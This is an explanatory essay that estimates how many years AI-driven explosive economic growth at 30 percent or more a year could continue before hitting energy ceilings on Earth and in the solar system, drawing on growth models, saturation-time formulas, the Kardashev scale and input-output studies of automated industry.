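# How quickly AI-driven explosive growth would reach physical limits

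## Explosive growth and the three ceilings

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means that the world economy grows by at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Some economists and AI researchers think this could happen once machines can do nearly all the work that people do. As long as more output takes more energy and materials, no economy could keep growing this fast for long, because every region of space has a limited supply of both, and growth of 30 percent a year would quickly exhaust it.

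The question here is how long growth of 30 percent a year could last if the economy reached that rate. Economists disagree about whether it ever will, and calculations about sunlight or ore can't settle that disagreement.

### Thirty percent a year

The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything it produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Tom Davidson pointed out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that GWP can double if people make twice as many things or if they make the same number of things twice as valuable. Past growth combined the two. The distinction starts to matter once energy runs short, because a better phone need not use more electricity than a worse one.

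GWP now grows by a little over 3 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund put growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and expected 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

The 30 percent threshold is also Davidson's. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a much longer study he wrote as a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses it as a round number that marks a tenfold speed-up. Because growth compounds, ten times the rate gives far more than ten times the result. The doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double, shows this most clearly.

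| | 3 percent a year | 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 23 years | 2.6 years |
| Time to grow tenfold | 78 years | 8.8 years |
| Growth over a century | 19-fold | about 2.5×10^11-fold |

At 3 percent, a century turns one factory into 19. At 30 percent it turns one factory into 250 billion.

Davidson illustrated the pace by imagining past technological changes happening ten times faster. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity to their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at that speed. The first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk time. By 2021, about 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken four years.

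Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers at Epoch AI, later tightened the definition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They count a year as explosive only if GWP exceeds 130 percent of its highest earlier level, so a world that lost half its output in a disaster and then recovered it would not qualify.

No large economy has sustained anything close to explosive growth. China averaged 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018, while it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson gives little weight to the lack of precedent, since 3 percent was once unprecedented too. In the data he used, annual growth in gross world product first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. But the early figures are very uncertain, and two tenfold increases in seven thousand years are weak evidence for a third.

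### Why AI might bring it about

The argument depends on the fact that an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. Without more workers to use them, extra machines soon add little. Davidson gives the example of laptops. Giving a billion excellent new laptops to the people who would benefit most would raise output, and a second billion would raise it by less. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and in standard models it keeps investment alone from sustaining growth.

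Now suppose that a company could build workers as well as the laptops they use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. In a thought experiment, Davidson goes further and imagines AI robots that can do any task a human labourer can, at lower cost. Part of each year's output could then go into making more of these workers, who would raise the next year's output and so allow still more to be made. Growth theorists would call labour "accumulable" in this case, because more output leads to more labour.

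For most of history, extra output meant extra food, which allowed the population to grow. More people came up with more ideas, which raised output further, so growth sped up. Then, from about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. That broke the loop, and income per person in the leading economies settled into growth of about 2 percent a year. On this account, machines that replace workers would restore the loop, because extra output could be used to build more of them. Doubling the factories and workers doubles output, and improving the designs as well more than doubles it, because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. With these increasing returns, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

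How much of past growth this explains is disputed. Most papers on very long-run growth favour a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, and the ancient data are too poor to settle this. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a growth model that includes the feedback loop to estimates of GWP going back 12,000 years, and got a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson does not trust that date by default, because the model assumes that population still rises with output. Such models also imply that growth should already be about 7 percent.

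Another objection is that ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. Using an estimate of this effect for the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth would still accelerate as long as doubling all the machines, including digital workers, raised output by about 60 percent without any new ideas. That condition is fairly undemanding.

They also showed that fast growth needs neither this reading of history nor any further invention. In their simplest model technology stands still, and output Y depends on the number of workers L, human or digital, and the stock of capital K:

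Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Savings buy more capital and more digital workers, which cost c dollars each. If the economy saves a share s of its output, its steady growth rate is proportional to s / c^0.7. With American figures for capital and labour, growth passes 30 percent a year when c is below $150,000 × s^(10/7). To price a digital worker, Erdil and Besiroglu took an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and calculated that hardware of that speed then cost about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20 percent, ordinary for a Western country, is enough.

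The $15,000 figure is the weak point because it covers only computing. Epoch AI's own plain-language summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, notes that the cost of robotic hardware is unclear and that a rush to buy chips could drive up their price. If a digital worker cost ten times as much, the same formula would give growth of about 6 percent a year, before allowing for wear and tear. That would still be twice today's rate, but it would not be explosive.

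Other bottlenecks could also limit growth. If one essential task can't be automated, total output depends on how fast that task gets done. Davidson gives the example of a cheese sandwich. Even if baking and cheesemaking are automated, the supply of sandwiches still depends on how fast someone can assemble them. Mining, slow physical experiments and regulation might limit a whole economy in the same way. He thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that a bottleneck of this kind would prevent 30 percent growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

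In 2021, Davidson estimated at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100. He multiplied a more than 30 percent chance that good enough AI would arrive in time by a more than one in three chance that explosive growth would follow. His central estimate, which he described as unstable, was around 25 percent in his summary and around 30 percent in an appendix to the full study. He thought stagnation was more likely, at about 40 percent, with GWP doubling only every 50 years or so. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

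Economists who answered an earlier survey on growth to 2100 would presumably have given explosive growth a much lower probability. Every one of them thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, though the organisers didn't mention advanced AI or ask about explosive growth. Of Davidson's own figures, the 30 percent chance of AI arriving in time is the most outdated, because it rests on forecasts older than any AI model now in wide use. The one-in-three figure, which depends on bottlenecks, some of them physical, has held up better.

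Epoch AI examined the physical limits and judged them too distant to stop explosive growth from starting. Energy use, for instance, could expand a thousandfold. That is a reasonable argument that explosive growth could begin, but it is less reassuring about how long it could last, because a thousandfold expansion takes only 26 years at 30 percent growth a year.

### Joules and watts, flows and stocks

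Energy, such as the amount stored in a barrel of oil, is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, such as the output of a power station, and is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so a 2,000-watt kettle that takes three minutes to boil uses 360,000 joules.

The world's energy supply in 2025 was 600 exajoules (6×10^20 joules), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of 19 terawatts (19 trillion watts), or about 2,300 watts per person, roughly the power an electric kettle uses while boiling. The total covers commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, so it leaves out firewood that people gather for themselves. Such gaps hardly matter here, because at 30 percent annual growth, an error of a fifth in the starting figure moves the date of any ceiling by about eight months.

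Energy use has been growing more slowly than the economy. It rose by 1.7 percent in 2025 and by an average of 1.4 percent a year over the preceding decade. According to the Energy Institute, energy demand grew sixfold over the past 75 years while the world economy grew 14-fold, so economic output per joule of energy more than doubled. If output per joule could keep rising without limit, GWP could keep growing even after energy use reached its ceiling.

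Natural resources are either flows or stocks, and each limits growth differently. Sunlight is a flow. It arrives at a fixed rate, and using it today leaves no less for tomorrow. An economy that runs on a flow can grow until it uses all of it, then stay that size. Coal and uranium are stocks, which people can use up as fast as they can dig. Fossil fuels still made up 86 percent of the world's energy supply in 2025. Metal ore is also a stock, but the iron in an old bridge can be reused in a new one, so ore limits how much machinery can exist at the same time.

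An economy that grows exponentially consumes as much of a resource in each doubling time as it did in all the time before. If a deposit turned out to be twice as large as anyone thought, the extra supply would make it last only 2.6 years longer at 30 percent growth a year.

### Earth, the solar system, the stars

A physical ceiling is the largest flow of energy, or stock of matter, available to an economy within a given region of space. The nearest ceiling is Earth's. The planet intercepts 174 petawatts of sunlight (1.74×10^17 watts), about 9,000 times what the world economy now uses. The usable share is smaller because clouds and ice reflect some of the light, and people, farms and forests need room. Switching to another source, such as nuclear fusion, would not remove the limit, because all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which the planet can shed only by radiating it to space.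 Growth of 30 percent a year would reach this ceiling within decades.

Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The ceiling for the solar system is that whole output, 3.8×10^26 watts, which is 20 trillion times present energy use. To capture it, an economy would have to surround the Sun with a very large number of separate collectors, called a Dyson swarm, built from the material of planets and asteroids. The supply of that material is also limited. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, it would reach even this ceiling in just over a century.

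Beyond it are the other stars, which set no single limit because what an economy can reach depends on how long it has been travelling. Nothing moves faster than light, so the region within reach is at most a sphere whose radius grows by one light year every year. The volume of a sphere increases with the cube of its radius, so when the travelling time doubles, the sphere holds roughly eight times as many stars. The needs of an economy that grows by 30 percent a year multiply by about eight every eight years, however large it has already become.

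## Calculating the years to a ceiling

An economy's saturation time is the number of years it can grow before it reaches a physical ceiling. It depends on how much energy the economy uses now, how large the ceiling is, and how fast energy use rises. Physicists have calculated saturation times since at least 1960, nearly always assuming growth of 1 to 3 percent a year, and have gotten answers of hundreds or thousands of years.

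### The formula

Call present energy use E, the ceiling C and the annual growth rate g, written as a decimal, so that 30 percent is 0.30. After one year the economy uses E × (1 + g), after two years E × (1 + g)^2, and after t years E × (1 + g)^t. It reaches the ceiling after T years, when

E × (1 + g)^T = C

Dividing both sides by E leaves (1 + g)^T = C/E. Taking logarithms brings the exponent down, which gives T × ln(1 + g) = ln(C/E), and therefore

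T = ln(C/E) / ln(1 + g)

Energy use growing 30 percent a year would take 34.8 years to match the sunlight that reaches Earth. The world uses 19 TW, or 1.9×10^13 watts, and the planet intercepts 1.74×10^17 watts, so C/E is about 9,200. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 9.12, and dividing it by the natural logarithm of 1.3, which is 0.262, gives the number of years.

Counting doublings gives the same answer without logarithms. Thirteen doublings multiply a quantity by 8,192, so energy use has to double slightly more than 13 times to grow 9,200-fold. At 2.6 years per doubling, that takes about 35 years.

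Some authors write growth as e^(rt), where r is the continuous growth rate, and the formula becomes T = ln(C/E)/r. Growth of 30 percent a year corresponds to r = 0.262. It is easy to use r = 0.30 by mistake, but that describes growth of 35 percent a year and lowers the answer to 30 years. At 1 percent, the two versions differ too little to matter.

The table gives saturation times in years. It includes growth of 100 percent, a doubling every year, because increasing returns could push growth well past 30 percent.

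| Ceiling | Multiple of present use | 3 percent | 30 percent | 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on Earth | 9,200 | 309 | 35 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 2×10^13 | 1,036 | 117 | 44 |
| Starlight of the whole galaxy, about 10^37 W (impossible: ignores the speed of light) | 5×10^23 | 1,850 | 208 | 79 |

No economy could reach the galactic ceiling in the times given in the last row, because parts of the galaxy are tens of thousands of light years away. The row shows how briefly even a galaxy's resources would prolong growth if distance were no obstacle.

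Exponential growth also makes a ceiling look remote until shortly before the economy reaches it. An economy growing 30 percent a year would be using only 7 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth ten years before using all of it.

### Why the growth rate matters more than the ceiling

The formula depends on the ceiling only through its logarithm. If the true ceiling is ten times higher than estimated, reaching it takes as much extra time as the economy needs to grow tenfold, which is 8.8 years at 30 percent growth, wherever the ceiling lies. The Sun's output is two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but at the same growth rate, moving from the smaller ceiling to the larger adds only 82 years.

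The growth rate affects saturation times much more than the size of the ceiling does. Halving the rate from 30 to 15 percent nearly doubles every saturation time, from 35 to 65 years for sunlight on Earth and from 117 to 219 years for the Sun's output. To delay saturation of the Sun's output by the same 102 years or so while still growing at 30 percent, an economy would need about 460 billion times that output, which is more than the light of the whole galaxy.

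So a forecaster who wants to know when explosive growth would run out of energy needs only a rough idea of the ceiling. Assuming that people could use half of Earth's sunlight rather than a tenth changes the date by about six years, while assuming growth of 20 percent a year rather than 40 changes the date of reaching the Sun's total output by 77 years.

### Sixty years of the same calculation

Early versions of this calculation came from people looking for aliens. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that astronomers look for civilisations that had surrounded their stars with habitats and machinery, which would give off heat. To show that the idea was not absurd, he argued in part that population and industry could expand by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years, at an average of only 1 percent a year.

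The formula gives just under 2,800 years for that expansion, so his figure is a fair rounding. He also put humanity's energy supply at 10^13 watts and the Sun's output at 4×10^26 watts, figures quoted in Preposterous Universe's *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet*. At 1 percent growth a year, supply would take slightly longer, about 3,150 years, to match the Sun's output.

For Dyson's purposes, 3,000 years was a short time because stars last for billions of years. Any industrial species that astronomers found would probably have reached its limits long ago. The exact growth rate hardly mattered. At 0.1 percent a year, energy use would take about 31,000 years to match the Sun's output, which is still brief in the life of a star. Dyson also said he was describing what might have happened around other stars, not predicting what humans would do.

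Four years later the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation uses about as much as humanity did in 1964, which he put at 4×10^12 watts. Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III the output of its galaxy. Kardashev calculated that if humanity's power use grew by 1 percent a year, it would become Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800.

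As Gurovich (2026) points out in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Kardashev's paper cites a projection that energy use would grow by 3 to 4 percent a year over the following sixty years, but uses 1 percent as a cautious assumption. At the projected rate, his estimate of 3,200 years would have been between 820 and 1,090. Later writers generally repeated the 1 percent figure.

Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan made a similar calculation in *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), but the version in circulation contains a mistake. According to *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006), a post on the interstellar flight site Centauri Dreams, they found that growth of one third of 1 percent a year would raise energy demand to 100,000 times the sunlight falling on Earth within 2,500 years. Growth at that rate would multiply demand by only about 4,100 in that time. From the roughly 5 TW the world used in the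 mid-1960s, demand would reach about 12 percent of the sunlight falling on Earth.

Readers of the post noticed the problem. One wondered whether the decimal point was misplaced and the rate should be 3.3 percent, but that would multiply energy use by 10^35. Another thought the authors meant 1 percent, which is much closer but still too high, since the stated result needs growth of just under 0.9 percent. Whether the error is in the book or in the retelling, nobody should quote the figure of one third of 1 percent.

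Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, later used the calculation for a different purpose, to argue that growth has to stop. His post *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), on his blog Do the Math, begins with energy use in the United States, which had grown by about 2.9 percent a year since 1650. He lowered the rate to 2.3 percent because that gives a convenient tenfold increase every century, and started from world energy use of 12 TW.

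Murphy first imagined solar panels on every square metre of land. About 70 percent of incoming sunlight stays in Earth's energy budget, land covers 28 percent of the globe, and he assumed the panels were 20 percent efficient. That leaves about 7,000 TW, almost 600 times what the world used at the time. If energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, it would reach that limit in 275 years. He then dropped the practical constraints one at a time. The 30 percent column below applies the formula to his ceilings, starting from 19 TW.

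| Ceiling | 2.3 percent (Murphy) | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land, 20 percent efficient | 275 years | 23 years |
| The same panels, 100 percent efficient | 345 years | 29 years |
| Perfect panels on the oceans as well | 400 years | 33 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,350 years | 117 years |

Perfectly efficient solar panels are physically impossible, but even they would add only 70 years of growth at Murphy's rate of 2.3 percent, and six years at 30 percent. Collecting the sunlight that Earth normally reflects would add another 16 years at his rate, or 16 months at 30 percent. Switching to another energy source doesn't help much either, because after about 1,400 years of 2.3 percent growth any source, including fusion, would have to produce more power than the Sun. Murphy estimated that using all hundred billion stars in the galaxy would add another 1,100 years.

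Dyson and Murphy drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same arithmetic. To Dyson, the few thousand years suggested that vast industries might already exist elsewhere. Murphy took the 1,350 years as proof that growth cannot continue, and he admitted that the assumptions behind the figure were deeply flawed. He thought energy growth would more likely slow as the population stopped growing.

Both of them used growth rates close to those of the past. In 2021, soon after Davidson's report on explosive growth appeared, someone on an online forum applied his 30 percent rate and noted that an economy growing that fast would reach the largest size the solar system could support within a century or two. (Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Davidson's, made a similar point that year by running 2 percent growth forward for 8,200 years.) The forum user asked whether anyone had published an estimate of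 that largest size, though the date of reaching it barely depends on the answer.

### When humanity would reach Type I

Kardashev's Type I soon stopped being useful as a milestone, because humanity passed it almost at once. Sagan later moved it to 10^16 watts, with Type II at 10^26 and Type III at 10^36, and allowed decimals in between. Gray, who searched for alien radio signals and extended the scale in 2020, gives a simple formula for it:

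K = log10(power in megawatts) / 10

By this measure humanity stood at 0.58 in 1800, 0.61 in 1900 and 0.72 in 2015. The present 19 TW corresponds to 0.73.

The Kardashev scale is logarithmic. Each step of 0.1 stands for a tenfold increase in power, so a civilisation at 0.73 uses about one five-hundredth of the power of a Type I civilisation. The rating is easy to misread as a percentage. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) asked why a civilisation already 73 percent of the way to Type I would need another 350 years.

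The estimate of 350 years comes from Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues, whose work the post describes. They thought exponential projections were oversimplified and somewhat optimistic, so they modelled fossil fuels, nuclear power and renewables separately, allowed for climate policy, and concluded that humanity could reach Type I by 2371. Growing from 19 TW in 2018 to 10^16 watts in 2371 requires an average of 1.8 percent a year, close to the historical rate. Their more careful method therefore gives a date only about 40 years later than a plain exponential at 2 percent.

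*2060* (2022), another projection of humanity's progress along the scale, cites a study that fitted a straight line to past values of K and got a date in the mid-24th century. That result is not really independent support for Jiang's date, because K is a logarithm and a straight line in K is therefore exponential growth in watts.

Other estimates of when humanity would reach Type I differ mostly because they are based on different growth rates. Gray used 1 percent a year and got roughly 600 years. A reader's note on an online copy of Dyson's paper gives a figure of 100 to 200 years from the physicist Michio Kaku. Starting from 19 TW, that would require growth of between 3.2 and 6.5 percent a year, which energy use has not sustained for any long period in the modern data. At 30 percent a year, humanity would reach Type I in 24 years. The rise from 0.58 to 0.72 on the scale between 1800 and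 2015 would have taken about 12 years at that rate.

Even the historical growth rate is uncertain. *2060* gives 2.43 percent a year for 1965 to 2020, whereas Gurovich gives 2.01 percent for 1965 to 2024. Much of the gap comes from Gurovich's method. His first and last data points, 4.95 TW and 20.2 TW, imply about 2.4 percent, but he fitted a single curve to all sixty years, which gives a lower rate because growth has slowed. He acknowledges that his margin of error of 0.03 percentage points is too narrow, because it treats each year as independent when years above or below the curve tend to cluster.

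His more important finding is that a straight line fits the past sixty years of data about as well as an exponential does. The straight line has world energy use rising by a constant 0.244 TW a year. If energy use instead grew by 2 percent a year, it would equal the sunlight reaching Earth about 460 years from today, while linear growth would take about 700,000 years. Linear growth would take 1.6×10^15 years to match the Sun's total output, by which time the Sun will have burned out.

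Gurovich's fit does not support the "statistical falsification" of exponential energy growth claimed in the paper's subtitle. He rules out growth at 1 percent, since the data clearly show more, but he cannot distinguish exponential from linear growth. He correctly adds that a constant growth rate does not allow for years when energy use fell, such as 2009 and 2020, but the formula only requires the average rate to be right over the whole period.

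He is more convincing when he says that the year in which exponential growth reaches Type II follows from an assumed growth rate, so it is not a prediction. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the traces that distant civilisations might leave, likewise treats projections to Type II and beyond as more speculative than the record of human energy use since the 1800s. The same caution applies to the figures of 35 and 117 years.

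### What the formula takes for granted

These calculations assume a constant growth rate, but a real economy would need time to speed up. If growth in energy use climbed steadily from 3 to 30 percent over twenty years, every date in the 30 percent column would come about eight and a half years later, counting from the start of the climb. If a disaster halved energy use, regaining the earlier level would take 2.6 years once 30 percent growth resumed. These delays are small compared with the effect of a lasting change in the growth rate, which depends on how fast an automated economy can build more of itself. If it can double every year, its energy use would reach the Sun's total output in 44 years.

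The formula also describes energy use, while explosive growth refers to economic output. The dates in the 30 percent column apply to an economy growing 30 percent a year only if its energy use grows at the same rate, which has not happened in the past. If energy use kept growing more slowly than output, as it has over the last 75 years, output growth of 30 percent would mean energy growth of about 19.5 percent, and the economy would reach the two ceilings after 51 and 172 years instead of 35 and 117.

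The third premise is that nothing slows growth until the economy reaches the ceiling. Balbi and Lingam note in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) that early writers on alien civilisations mostly assumed a technological species would keep expanding. But the best sites and richest ores are used first, so growth would probably slow well before the economy used all the available sunlight.

A standard way to describe such a slowdown is the logistic curve, on which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already in use. An economy on this curve that began growing at 30 percent a year would use half of Earth's sunlight after 35 years, whereas under the simple formula it would use all of it by then. Its growth would have slowed to about 14 percent a year. It would take another eight years to reach 90 percent of the ceiling and would never reach the ceiling itself.

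## How fast an automated economy could reproduce itself

The 30 percent threshold is a definition, not an estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow. Faster growth would reach every physical limit sooner. When machines do all the work, the maximum growth rate depends on how long the existing factories, mines and power stations would need to duplicate themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula can't give that time because it treats capital as a single quantity that savings can buy. A physical estimate has to track steel, electricity and machine tools separately.

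### A toy economy

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. For example, a toy economy might have two industries: mills that make steel and workshops that turn the steel into machines. Both need machines to operate. Each machine in a mill produces 4 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in a workshop builds 2 new machines a year, using 2 tonnes of steel for each.

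In an economy with 100 machines, 50 in steel mills and 50 in workshops, the mills make 200 tonnes of steel a year, exactly what the workshops need to build 100 machines. The economy therefore builds one new machine a year for each machine in use, and because new machines start work at once, it grows at a continuous rate r of 1 per year. If a fifth of the machines wear out each year, replacing them takes a fifth of the output, so r falls to 0.8 and the economy doubles in a little over ten months.

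No other division of the machines gives faster growth. With 80 in the workshops and 20 in the mills, the mills make only enough steel for 40 new machines a year. With 20 in the workshops and 80 in the mills, the workshops can again build only 40, and unused steel piles up. An economy that starts with the wrong proportions has to correct them before it can grow at the fastest rate.

The calculation for a real economy has the same form. If x is the list of every industry's output, then

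x = Ax + Dx + rBx

Here Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel that goes into cars. Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and rBx is the new equipment the economy needs to grow at rate r. No output goes to consumers. The Von Neumann growth rate is the only value of r that balances the equation with every industry producing something.

### American industry without workers

Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to the United States. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy. His main data are the government's input-output tables for 2017, which list what each industry buys from every other. He used 398 industries and added official figures on how much equipment each has, how quickly it wears out, and how many hours a week plants run.

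The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, as Binder recounts in a shorter article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

Binder assumed that robots and AI do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. To account for the cost of replacing workers, he added robots and computing to each industry's needs. He priced a robot body at $30,000, which it would pay back in about six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and could replace more than a hundred workers if matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second. The plausible range for the brain's calculation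 rate spans four orders of magnitude.

The results depend on how many hours the machines run. All the rates below are continuous, so they can be used directly as r in the saturation formula.

| How intensively plants run | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Rate if robots and computing cost ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.33 |
| At full capacity during present shifts | 0.72 | 12 months | 0.42 |
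| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 11 months | 0.46 |
| Every hour of every week | 1.26 | 7 months | 0.69 |

Binder's central rate, in the third row, is 0.788 per year compounded continuously, which equals annual growth of 120 percent. That is four times the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. He found comparable rates for other rich countries using a coarser version of the calculation.

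Erdil and Besiroglu's argument was vulnerable to the cost of a digital worker. A tenfold increase in that cost cut growth from 30 percent a year to about 6. In Binder's calculation, the same increase cuts the rate by less than half. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives labour a weight of 0.7 in total output, whereas Binder's fastest-growing economy spends little on replacing labour. Robots make up 1.4 percent of its output and data centres 0.5 percent. Most of the rest is construction, machinery, metals and other heavy industry. Machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today.

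### What brings the rate down

The central rate leaves out several things that would slow a real economy. The table gives the effect of each change on its own.

| Change | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| None (central rate) | 0.79 |
| Mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 0.70 |
| Mines and wells need five times as much equipment | 0.50 |
| New buildings come into use after six months and equipment after five weeks | 0.66 |
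| New buildings come into use after two years and equipment after five weeks | 0.48 |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 0.50 |
| Solar power with batteries replaces fossil fuels | 0.45 |

The faster an economy grows, the more growth it loses to delays. At the central rate, materials that sit in a half-built factory for two years could otherwise have multiplied nearly fivefold. On average, though, materials wait only about half the construction time, because builders don't need them all on the first day. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish most structures in three to six months.

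Binder estimated that as mineral deposits get poorer, the extra cost of mining metals would lower the rate by only about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings. Oil and gas account for nearly all of the reduction in the table's rows on mines and wells. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. An automated economy would therefore have to switch to electricity fairly early, which would slow its growth substantially. The solar figure is also optimistic, because it allows for only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this is too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

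People would also consume some of the output. Binder combined more expensive extraction, delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and a standard economic model of how much people save. The economy then reinvested a little over half of its output, and the rate fell to 0.32 per year. That is 38 percent annual growth, just above the threshold for explosive growth. If plants ran only as many hours as they do now, the rate would be 0.23, or 26 percent growth, which is below the threshold.

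Even 38 percent may be too high. The combined estimate represents the switch away from fossil fuels as a doubling of extraction costs, which lowers the rate only to 0.70. Binder's direct calculations for nuclear and solar power gave 0.50 and 0.45. At those rates, an economy that reinvested half its output would grow by 25 to 28 percent a year, before accounting for delays.

Binder concludes that no combination of resource limits and delays can bring his growth rates down to the few percent that most economists expect. His figures support that, but they give less support to the idea that growth would comfortably exceed 30 percent with present technology.

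### Getting there from today's economy

The United States has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories for this kind of growth. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long changing this mix would take if people kept consuming at least as much as they do now. Binder measured the economy's size by its energy supply, because every industry needs energy and energy supply expands more slowly than the other industries that matter for growth.

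If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy supply doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If it reinvests 30 percent and the delay is a full year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent brings no further gain, since the industries that make machinery and metals can't expand any faster. Scrapping old assets to reuse their parts doesn't help much, because people still need most of those assets and the parts of a house are of little use in building a steel mill.

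Binder also tried a simpler model, in which investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate robot-run sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 percent, roughly what the country now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. Like the ceiling in the saturation formula, the size of the initial investment affects the timing only logarithmically.

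### Faster methods from the past

Companies chose today's production methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. Neither would be true of an automated economy, so in Part 3 of the series, Binder let the methods change but assumed no new technology.

Factories without people need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They also have less use for durable equipment. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a thirty-year machine wears out, so a cheaper machine that lasts a few years is the better choice.

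Old production methods also become attractive again. Since 1947 American industry has replaced workers with ever more equipment, which raised output per worker but made industry slower to reproduce itself. Binder calculates that its Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved over that time. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simple machinery may suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five workers and a lot of equipment. For 97 goods that he could compare across the decades, Binder had a computer pick the cheapest method from five years.

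Together these changes raise Binder's estimate to between 1 and 2 per year, a doubling every four to eight months. The best-supported change is removing what only human workers need, which gives 0.88 per year after accounting for delays. The others rest on rougher guesses, such as how flimsy a machine can be before it breaks too often. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of scarcer resources for the new methods.

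Delays limit how much better methods can achieve. Suppose existing capital produces new capital at a rate k, but each item takes a time τ to come into use. The growth rate then has to satisfy

r = k × e^(−rτ)

With k at 2 per year and a delay of six months, the economy grows at 1.13 per year. Machines ten times as productive would raise that rate only to 3.5 per year. To grow much faster, an economy has to shorten the delay as well as improve the machines.

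### Energy payback time

Energy supply sets a separate speed limit. The energy payback time of a power system is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day pays back its energy in ten days. Even if all of that energy goes into making more panels, and everything else they need is free, the number of panels can grow by at most a tenth per day. In general

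r ≤ 1 / payback time

so the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.69 times the payback time.

Binder calculated that present-day solar panels take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used throughout their supply chain. That limits growth to 0.64 per year. The limit for the whole economy is lower, at 0.48, because it must also build everything else. With today's mix of fuels, the same calculation gives 1.15.

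Power supply is such a tight constraint that better methods elsewhere hardly help a solar economy. Removing the offices and other human comforts raised the rate of the fossil-fuelled economy from 0.79 to 1.15. For the solar economy, the rate went from 0.45 to 0.48. (The two solar calculations differ in detail, so the comparison is approximate.)

Binder then designed a solar power system to generate the energy used to build it as quickly as possible. Most of the material in an ordinary panel protects it outdoors for 25 years. Binder's panel would only need to last one year, so it could be a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The active layers would be perovskites, crystals that absorb light so well that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. Batteries that turn iron ore into iron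 and back would store power for the night, and aluminium lines would transmit it.

Building the system, including storage and 1,000 km of transmission, takes about 0.90 megajoules for each watt it supplies on average. The system supplies that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. Cables, converters and pylons account for nearly two thirds of the construction energy. If factories stood next to the panels, the system would supply the energy used to build it in 4.3 days.

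A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling every week, but it doesn't count the factories. An aluminium smelting cell has to run for 16 days before the energy that has passed through it equals the energy that went into building it. In today's economy that cost is spread over years of production and barely matters. In an economy growing at rate r, the average machine is only 1/r old, so each tonne of aluminium has to carry more of the cost of the smelter. Adding up all the steps, Binder arrived at

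10.4r + 154r² = 1

with r measured per day. The second term represents the factories. Without it, r would be 0.096 per day. With it, r is 0.054, and the doubling time rises from 7 days to 13.

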